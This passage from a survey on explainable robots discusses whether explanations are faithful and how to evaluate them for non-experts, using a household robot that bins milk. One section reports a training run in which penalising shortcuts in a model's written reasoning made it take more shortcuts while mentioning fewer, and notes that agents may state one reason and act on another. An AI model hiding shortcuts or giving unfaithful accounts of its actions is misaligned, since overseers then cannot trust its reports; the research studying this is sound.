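To test HEXAR, Love and colleagues set up 20 situations, for example by blocking the robot's way or leaving it plugged into its charger. They recorded three versions of each and asked three questions about every recording, such as "What happened?" and "Why did it take you so long?" Three of the researchers then judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

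| | HEXAR | All explainers, with answers combined | One language model for the whole robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Gave the root cause and nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 10.05 s | 7.86 s |

The system that combined all the explainers nearly always found the root cause, but it often added something false. In one situation, the robot couldn't fetch coffee because it was charging, which disables navigation. HEXAR gave only this reason. The combined system gave it too, but falsely added that the plan was wrong because the robot should have gone to the kitchen first. Most of this system's false statements came from the planning explainer, which reported faults in the plan when something else had caused the problem. An owner would have trouble spotting such an addition, because it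 sounds reasonable and follows a correct explanation.

Love and colleagues used Phi-4, a small language model that runs on an ordinary graphics card. A larger model might handle irrelevant material better, which would narrow the gap. The 180 answers also come from only 20 situations, so they are not fully independent.

The milk case would be a harder test than most of these situations, because no skill failed and the plan was valid. The selector would have to rely on the question, which would probably lead it to choose the planning explainer and overlook the misreading. HEXAR chose the wrong explainer only once in 180 cases, for a similar reason. The planner had left out a trip to the living room, and the user asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" This sounds like a question about navigation, so the selector picked the navigation explainer, which answered that it didn't have enough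 information.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. An agent can write down one reason and act on another, so a chain of thought may not explain the action, even though it is in ordinary words and can't be an excuse made up afterwards. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a chain of thought can omit factors that influenced the answer, and that people may accept a fluent rationale anyway.

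Training can make such omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report:

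- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%.
- At the start of training, the model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took. By the end, it failed to mention 36.4%.

In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. The experiment was small, was not part of any production model, and did not involve a robot. But it suggests a risk in training robots to give explanations that owners like. A robot that loses points for writing "I didn't check the date properly" could learn either to check the date or just to leave out that sentence.

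Some robots and self-driving cars now write out their reasoning too. They use *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. An annotator compared a driving model's written reasoning in 200 scenes before and after extra training by reinforcement learning. After the training, the planned path was often closer to an expert driver's even when the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so at least some of the improvement seems not to have depended on the written reasoning.

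The structure of such a model leaves room for this. Let o be what the cameras show, z the written reasoning and a the planned path. The model first writes z and then chooses a:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The last factor depends on both z and o, so the car can steer by the camera images and ignore what it has written. Foutter and colleagues divide the reasoning into a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre such as "turn right" (z₃). In their ideal of a faithful model, each step depends only on the one before:

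π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Now the images can affect the steering only through the text. If someone replaced "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would turn right, whatever the cameras showed.

This ideal is too strict to apply literally. The words "turn right" don't determine how sharply to turn on a particular street, so a car couldn't steer safely by them alone. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and use a weaker test in practice. They check five pairs for consistency, including the description and the images, the justification and the description, and the path and the manoeuvre. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to score this consistency and used its scores as a reward. By their measure, faithfulness improved by 4% and 18% over two other training methods.

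As they point out, consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model could write a consistent story and compute the path some other way. They regard consistency as necessary, but this seems to hold only if the machine sees correctly. Suppose the household robot misreads a carton dated 13 March and writes, "The date is 3 March, so the milk has expired, so I will bin it." A checker that compared this with the photograph would mark it as inconsistent, even though it faithfully reports the misreading the robot acted on. The check therefore partly measures whether the reasoning is correct.

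### Changing the cited cause

A more direct test of an explanation is to change the cause it cites and see whether the behaviour changes as it should. In the milk example, a programmer can change one of the robot's three readings (a confidence of 0.97, a date four days past and a carton opened two days ago) and rerun its decision tree.

| Explanation | Change | New action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
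| "The date had passed" | Make the date tomorrow | Keep the milk | Passes |
| "I didn't ask because I was sure of the date" | Lower the confidence to 0.50 | Ask the owner | Passes |
| "Someone opened it too long ago" | Make it opened today | Bin the milk | Fails |
| "It smelled sour" | None possible, since the robot has no data on smells | None | Fails |

A faithful explanation can fail this test if the robot had a second reason that was sufficient on its own. For example, an expired carton may also have been open for nine days. If the programmer made the date later, the robot's decision wouldn't change, and she might wrongly conclude that the date didn't matter. To avoid this, she can check which of the robot's own tests produced the decision, or remove the other reason and then change the date again.

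Some systems use such changes to *produce* explanations. When the robot asks people for help, HEXAR uses an explainer from *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations* that builds a causal model and looks for a change that would have led to a different result. Its answers take the form "Y happened because X was x; if X had been x\*, Y\* would have happened instead." A language model then makes the sentence sound more natural, but it doesn't have to work out the cause.

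When a robot's model writes out its reasoning, researchers can edit the text and see whether the robot acts differently. Two studies did this with the same robot-arm model, DeepThinkVLA, and reached rather different conclusions.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a corrupted instruction made the robot fail more often. The researchers then replaced the robot's reasoning with what it had written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, so the robot was using its written reasoning.

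*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) edited particular claims in the robot's reasoning, such as whether it was holding the object or what it should do next. The table gives the share of short action sequences in which the gripper command then differed from the original.

| Edit to the reasoning | Gripper command differed |
|---|---|
| Remove it | 18.6% |
| Reverse the stated choice of action | 18.8% |
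| Replace it with gibberish | 22.2% |

If the robot had been following the text, reversing the stated action should have had a specific effect on the gripper. Instead, the reversal changed the commands about as often as deleting the text did, and less often than gibberish did. A test that checked only whether behaviour changed would have counted this reasoning as faithful. The test also has to check that the change goes in the direction the text implies.

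The two results are compatible if the robot relies on the text for some things and not for others. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* found that corrupting the reasoning did the most harm in tasks where only language determined the goal. When the instruction was corrupt, the reasoning was the robot's best source for what to do. When the instruction was intact and the camera showed the object, the robot could perhaps ignore a false sentence about either. In that case, the reasoning might explain the robot's choice of object fairly well but its movements poorly.

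Researchers can also edit the scene instead of the text. In one of Foutter and colleagues' examples, a car changes lanes and its reasoning mentions a fallen tree. They remove such obstacles from the images and check whether the car then drives straight. This shows whether the tree influenced the action, whereas editing the text shows whether the reasoning did.

The tree matters more to a passenger who wants to know why the car changed lanes. An explanation can be faithful without having caused the action. A sentence that a program writes from the logs an hour later can't have influenced the action, but it can still give the right cause. Written reasoning that the robot ignored could also be faithful, though only by luck or because the text and the action both depended on the same facts.

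### Condition, virtue or matter of degree?

Some researchers would not call an unfaithful account an explanation. Arnold and colleagues' demand for accuracy suggests this view, as does Lewis's account, because "it smelled sour" gives no information about the causal history of the robot's action. Ehsan and colleagues are less clear, since they write that explanation implies an accurate account but also call rationalisation a form of explanation.

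An explanation should report how the robot actually decided because the owner may act on it. She may clean the camera, complain to the manufacturer or stop the robot from throwing out food. An unfaithful explanation points her to the wrong remedy, and she is more likely to follow it if it sounds plausible.

Others treat faithfulness as one virtue among several, and some faithful explanations are useless. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses programs that classify a text in two stages. A *selector* highlights some of the words, and a *predictor* classifies the text from those words alone. The highlighting is faithful in the usual sense because the predictor had no other input. But the selector could classify the text itself and encode the result in its highlighting, for instance by choosing words near the beginning for "positive"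 and near the end for "negative". The reader would assume that the meaning of the words mattered when only their position did.

Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether this could happen in practice. They trained another model to guess a program's verdict on film reviews from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one program, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As they note, this doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

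Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a faithful explanation must also work the way people will assume it works. A robot might have a component called "freshness check" that only reads dates. "I binned the milk because it failed the freshness check" would accurately describe the program but mislead the owner. This is a good argument that faithfulness isn't enough. It doesn't show that a robot may give up faithfulness for something else, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that it does.

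Every explanation also leaves something out, which suggests that faithfulness is a matter of degree. "I read the date as 3 March" omits the robot's confidence in that reading, the rule about expired food and millions of calculations in the vision system. If any omission made an explanation unfaithful, only the complete log would be faithful, and few people would call that an explanation.

These positions conflict less if we separate what an explanation cites from what it leaves out. Every cause it cites should have contributed to the decision in the way the explanation describes, so "it smelled sour" fails this condition even if the explainee finds it satisfying. The explanation can include more or less, depending on the explainee and her question.

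An explanation can still mislead by leaving out a cause. Suppose the robot whose manufacturer has a deal with a dairy throws out only rival brands, and only once they have expired. "The date had passed" cites a real cause and passes the test, because the robot would have kept the carton if the date had been later. But if the owner wants to know why the robot threw out this carton rather than the equally old one beside it, the robot should cite the brand under Lipton's condition, because the cartons differ in brand but not in age.

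Rationalisation is still useful when nobody will act on the explanation, for example to make a game character more lifelike. The case is harder for a robot with a learned policy and no usable record of why it acted, because a rationalisation may be the only fluent answer it can give. It could instead answer that it doesn't know, as HEXAR did when it chose the wrong explainer. The researchers rightly counted that answer as a failure to find the cause, but the owner would at least have known to look elsewhere.

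## How to tell whether an explanation is adequate for a non-expert

A faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. If the robot tells its owner that it threw out the milk because it read the date as 3 March, she may find this clear and still not realise that it could misread the date on the next carton. Researchers disagree about what an explanation has to achieve for a non-expert, and use at least five standards.

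| Standard | Usual measure | Applied to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rating scale | Does she find the explanation clear, useful and detailed enough? |
| Understanding | Her own description of how the system works | Can she say how the robot decides what to bin? |
| Prediction | Prediction task | Can she tell what it will do with a smudged date? |
| Calibrated trust | Reliance on right and wrong advice | Does she accept its good decisions and stop its bad ones? |
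| Performance | Team score | Do she and the robot waste less good food? |

### Satisfaction

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, separate the *goodness* of an explanation from users' *satisfaction* with it. To judge goodness, researchers, ideally not those who built the system, inspect the explanation and answer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is detailed enough. Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel they sufficiently understand the system. Researchers measure it by having users work with the system and then rate seven statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

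The two lists cover nearly the same points, so they differ mainly in who answers and when. A roboticist might find "I read the date as 3 March" detailed enough because she knows that cameras misread print. The owner may not know this and could reasonably want more detail. Some of the goodness questions seem out of place, since an outside researcher can hardly judge whether an explanation satisfies somebody else.

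The case for satisfaction is that people choose to use what they like. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people chose between pairs of AI teammates. Their ratings of the teammates predicted these choices with 84% and 81% accuracy in two versions of the task, while objective measures predicted them with 62% accuracy. The study was not about explanations, but it suggests that an owner could switch off a helpful feature if she finds it annoying.

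The weakness of a rating scale is that people can rate their understanding highly without having to spell it out. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that asking them to spell out their understanding can correct this.

Rating scales are still common in robotics. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three conditions using scales for trust and satisfaction. One condition scored highest on both, and the researchers conclude that clear and informative explanations contribute to trust. However, the difference in how dependable the robot seemed was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.134), and the differences in usefulness and satisfaction were only narrowly significant (p = 0.046).

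The scales may also leave out things that matter with robots. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that many of the scales come from work on programs that classify medical images or decide on loans. A robot may need to get the user's attention politely or point at the carton it is talking about, and those programs don't.

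### Understanding

An owner who understands how her robot works can deal with situations that nobody has explained to her. To test her understanding, researchers can ask her to describe how it works and compare her answer with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of an expert's account of a car's cruise control, which they break down into ten concepts, seven relations and six statements. The researcher then counts how many of these the user mentions.

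For the household robot, the expert's account might contain four statements:

- It reads dates with a camera.
- It sometimes misreads them.
- It bins food whose date has passed.
- It asks only when it is unsure of the date.

If the owner mentions only the first and third of the four points, she scores 50%. But she has missed the two that would help her prevent another mistake, so a simple count can overstate how useful her understanding is.

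Hoffman and colleagues also describe a *glitch detector* task, in which people look for errors in an explanation. For example, the owner could read an account that includes the false claim that the robot smells the milk. This takes less time than analysing an interview, but the researcher has to decide in advance which mistakes to plant.

Different methods of assessing understanding can give different results. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behaviour, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited or incorrect understanding of it. They therefore recommend using more than one method. Analysing what people say is laborious, but they think a representative group of 10 to 12 participants is enough.

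### Prediction

A quicker test is to ask people what the agent will do and count the correct answers. Wachowiak and colleagues distinguish two versions. In *forward simulation*, the person sees a new situation and predicts the agent's output, such as what the robot will do with a smudged date. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees a wrong output and says what would have to change for the agent to get it right.

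Gyevnar and Towers argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should test whether explanations affect what people do, because opinions alone don't show whether an explanation serves its purpose. One test they discuss is asking people to predict the agent's next action. These predictions are easy to check, but people may get them right by guessing, and one action out of thousands reveals little about what the agent is trying to achieve. An explanation that mentions the next action also gives away the answer. Asking people to predict the agent's goal avoids some of these problems, but researchers then have to train several agents with different goals.

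*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man from explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) explanations of its decisions. The researchers trained one agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as fast as possible. They recruited 100 people online, showed them moments from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, then rated from 1 to 5 how easy it had been to identify the goal and how well the explanation had helped them understand it.

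| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. People thought they understood the goal almost as well from a statement of the next action as from the video, but they were right far more often with the video. Their ratings of ease and understanding also did not correlate with their accuracy within each type of explanation.

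For some explanations, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. People who were "very confident" after reading the agent's next action were right only 21% of the time, although this figure comes from just 48 answers. With the video, very confident answers were right 60% of the time.

The maps misled people. For each of the four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for the same goal, neural networks rely on different parts of the picture from those people consider important. A viewer who sees the dots highlighted may conclude that the agent's goal is to eat them, when the network may be using them for something else.

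The comparison is somewhat unfair to the last two explanations in the table, because their designers meant them to explain single actions rather than goals. Much of the score for the description of expected rewards also comes from the agent whose goal was to lose a life, since only that agent expected negative rewards. Every group saw an explanation, so we can't tell how much people would have worked out from the game alone. We can be more confident in the mismatch between ratings and accuracy, because it doesn't depend on having a group without explanations.

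The video did best even though it gives no reasons and so isn't an explanation in Miller's sense. A good demonstration can therefore raise scores on prediction tasks as much as a good explanation can. People can also predict correctly for the wrong reasons. If most of the cartons at the back of the fridge are old, the owner could learn that the robot bins cartons from the back, and be right nearly every time without knowing that it reads dates.

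### Trust as people report it

In a review, Wallkötter and colleagues sorted studies of explainable robots and virtual characters by what each study measured and found. Trust, which researchers usually measured with questionnaires, was the most common outcome. Other outcomes included robustness, which means avoiding failures in the interaction, and efficiency, which means finishing the task sooner. Some studies measured more than one of these.

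| Outcome | Improved | No significant difference | Got worse | No statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 papers | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Robustness | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Wallkötter and colleagues conclude that explainability clearly helps virtual agents build trust, and they find some support for the same effect in physical agents. But eight of the 18 papers on trust had no statistical test. Trust also never fell, which is odd because a good explanation should sometimes lower it. Perhaps most of the robots deserved more trust than people gave them at first, or perhaps researchers were less likely to publish results showing that trust fell.

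Higher trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it, and a questionnaire can't establish whether it does. On one item of the trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues, users rate how much they agree that they can count on the tool to be correct all the time. An owner who knows that her robot misreads one date in twenty should disagree, so she would score lower than an owner who trusts it blindly. Hoffman and colleagues themselves want measures that detect justified mistrust as well as trust.

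Trust scores partly reflect the person rather than the explanation. In Winikoff's study of the pancake robot and the rescue drone, people who generally trusted technology more also trusted these systems more (correlations of 0.52 and 0.38). Winikoff excluded 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks because their answers to a short question about trust didn't match those on a longer questionnaire.

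Trust can also rise without any gain in understanding, even when both are self-reported. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by choosing which ones to try next. Total trust scores rose with visual, rule-based and ordinary-language explanations, but the questionnaire items on understanding the system and predicting its behaviour showed no such gain.

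Ratings can recover quickly after a failure, even if nobody has fixed the cause. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) reports an online video experiment in which people soon considered a robot reliable again if it succeeded after failing, without any apology or explanation. Physical slips lowered perceived reliability the most, and errors in recognising objects or planning lowered it the least. The misread date is an error of the second kind, so it might reduce trust only a little, and an afternoon without errors might restore that trust even if the camera were still as unreliable as before.

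### Following right and wrong advice

Researchers can test calibration more directly by giving people both right and wrong advice and recording what they accept. An explanation improves calibration if it increases the difference between the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they accept. If it raises both shares equally, it has only made people more compliant.

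In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran such a test with a language model that answered questions from a difficult engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. The rates for wrong answers in this table follow from the other figures Palod and colleagues report.

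| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (R) | Wrong answers accepted (W) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A household robot could do something similar by saying, "I read the date as 3 March, but there is a mark in front of the 3 that could be a 1."

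Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because the model's written reasoning tied with those arguments for the most correct judgements. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the gap between 54% and 60% could be due to chance. The written reasoning still did badly on satisfaction, as people rated it and its summary the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

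Other recent experiments also found explanations more persuasive than informative. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The effect on wrong advice was not measurably different, so the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their minds. When they disagreed with the system, people without experience of AI switched to 51.0% of its correct suggestions and 40.2% of its wrong ones. People with experience switched to 47.1% and 32.3%, respectively, so they were more cautious overall and slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad.

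These experiments used advice from software, but people also follow robots too readily. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) presented people with a family healthcare robot that contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot, whether it communicated with low or high transparency. Many did so even when they suspected it had malfunctioned or someone had interfered with it.

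Reliance has its own problems as a measure. Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If p is the share of all answers that are right, then

false trust = W(1 − p) / [Rp + W(1 − p)]

With the one-sided argument, people accepted 75% of right answers (R = 0.75) and 58% of wrong ones (W = 0.58). When half the answers are right (p = 0.5), false trust is therefore 44%, meaning that 44% of the accepted answers are wrong. If 95% of the answers were right and people accepted them at the same rates, false trust would be 4%. Palod and colleagues chose a system that was wrong half the time because differences between explanations are hard to detect when the system is nearly perfect. But people might learn to rely on a good household robot differently, so these acceptance rates may not apply to it.

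People may also follow wrong advice without believing it. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), a navigation assistant sometimes gave the wrong direction. Participants who recognised the error sometimes went that way anyway because they already expected their destination to be there. A researcher who looked only at which way they turned would blame the assistant's explanation for a mistake they might have made without it.

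### Performance with the agent

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) recommends evaluating the person and the machine together, as well as each separately. Joint evaluation measures what people usually want from a robot. For example, an owner who wastes less food with a robot's help has benefited, whatever she says on a questionnaire. Researchers can record how long a task takes, how many errors the team avoids or how many correct decisions it makes.

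These scores can conflict. Wachowiak and colleagues give the example of an explanation that a person must read before approving the agent's decision, which prevents errors but makes the task take longer. The time needed to give and follow explanations may partly explain the mixed results for efficiency in the review by Wallkötter and colleagues.

Whether explanations improve people's performance also depends on how accurate the robot is. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment with a simulated robot that searched places for threats and reported whether each place was safe. Each participant completed three eight-place missions with one version of the robot. One version was always right, and another had a faulty camera, so it missed threats that only the camera could have detected. Some robots gave no explanation, some reported a confidence level and some reported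 what two or three of their sensors had detected. People working with the faulty robot made better decisions when it gave better explanations. People working with the perfect robot only had to follow its advice, so explanations could hardly have improved their decisions.

An explanation that identifies which sensor a robot relied on is useful because the person can then check what that sensor might have missed. This helps when a camera is faulty, like the one that misread the milk. Researchers who test only reliable robots may therefore underestimate the value of good explanations.

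A good team score doesn't prove that the explanation worked, because a team can often succeed without one. For example, an owner whose robot sorts the fridge perfectly for a year may never find out that it can't smell. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a person may complete a task with an agent's help while keeping her misconceptions or becoming too dependent on the agent. They recommend testing whether her knowledge and skills last beyond the assisted task.

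### How far the experiments apply to a real home

Most of these participants were not much like the owner, and none had paid for the robot or lost food because of it. Towers and colleagues recruited native English speakers in North America and the UK, who answered 16 questions about a computer game in a median of 14 minutes. In the kitchen study by Wang and colleagues, people from universities saw only a picture of the robot. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 30 students and academic staff only watched a real mobile robot and filled in a survey. Twenty-two of them preferred it to explain itself.

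Online studies with videos or pictures are useful for comparing the wording of explanations, because researchers can show the same scene to hundreds of people. They are less useful for finding out whether someone will notice an explanation while she is cooking, or obey a robot standing beside her.

A robot's physical presence can also change how people respond to an explanation. *Let people fail!* (2024) compared a humanoid robot with a computer that gave the same kinds of explanation. Contrastive explanations from the computer made people act faster, while those from the robot made people more inclined to follow the advice. An experiment with only the computer would not have revealed the second effect, which matters more for safety.

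The timing of a study can also affect its results. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a review which found that people's trust in robots tends to start low and rise with experience, while trust in AI without a body often starts high and falls. A single session measures only early trust, so it may make explanations look more necessary for robots, and less necessary for software, than they would after a month. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly rather than once at the end. They also mention evidence that people form reasonable ideas about an AI system in fewer than ten trials. This supports the use of short experiments, but ten trials would probably not reveal the errors of a camera that misreads one date in a hundred.

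The result of testing an explanation can depend on what it is compared with. A robot that explains itself might be rated higher than a silent one just because it talks. Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022), in *Explain yourself!*, controlled for this by having two simulated robots play a competitive board game, where one explained its moves and the other only announced them. People found the explaining robot more lively and human-like, but not more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe.

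Comparing an explanation with an announcement or a restatement of the action is useful for testing whether the reasons matter. For a designer deciding whether the robot should speak at all, the right comparison is a silent robot, especially since Winikoff found that full explanations sometimes did worse than none. Ideally, an experiment would include both comparisons. It should probably also include a rival method, as Wachowiak and colleagues recommend, because doing better than a sentence that gives no reasons is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

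### Choosing a standard

Wachowiak and colleagues advise researchers to say exactly what they are evaluating, for example an explanation's effect on performance, instead of just saying that they evaluated the explanation. The right standard depends on what the explanation is for:

- Satisfaction is a reasonable standard for a toy or a game character, where little depends on whether people understand it correctly.
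- Understanding matters most for someone who has to configure the robot or find out what went wrong.
- Prediction matters to people who share a space with the robot and need to know what it will do next.
- Reliance on right and wrong advice is the best test when the robot can be wrong and the person can overrule it.
- Performance is the natural standard for a team with a clear task, such as assembling furniture, provided the researchers count errors as well as speed.

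If a robot throws out a woman's milk when she isn't there to overrule it, a good explanation should help her predict which other cartons are at risk and decide whether to let the robot keep throwing out food by itself. Her satisfaction with the explanation also matters, because she won't read explanations she finds tiresome, but it can't replace the other two criteria.

Some researchers combine several measures. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) asked 70 people to identify why an agent had failed, and also measured their satisfaction, trust and mental effort. This design can show whether an explanation that people like also helps them find the fault. Checking whether the explanation is faithful requires a separate test of the agent.

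Researchers still disagree about how much weight to give people's own reports. Towers and colleagues think these reports show at best what people prefer, and may mislead about whether an explanation works. Gyevnar and Towers would keep them alongside other measures, as would Hoffman and colleagues. Winikoff treats higher trust as a sign that an explanation is effective when the system is trustworthy, whereas Mirsky and colleagues want to judge success by whether people delegate, check and intervene appropriately. The evidence supports Mirsky and colleagues when mistakes could have serious consequences, because people in these experiments often accepted wrong advice and misjudged what they had understood.

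Researchers also disagree about whether a good explanation is a short one. One set of measures in the survey by Wachowiak and colleagues penalises explanations for every extra rule, but another study they cite found that people preferred complex explanations with several causes. Wachowiak and colleagues conclude that the right level of complexity depends on the context, which seems right. For example, a robot's owner may want only one cause when in a hurry, but all of them when deciding whether to return the robot to the shop.

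No measure determines what score is good enough, because that depends on the task. Hoffman and colleagues compare two surgeons who each succeed in 90% of operations. That rate would be extraordinary for a spinal surgeon, but a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome, a common wrist problem, might well be in trouble with anything lower. Similarly, an owner who can predict nine out of ten of her robot's decisions probably understands it well enough to let it sort the fridge, but not her medicines.
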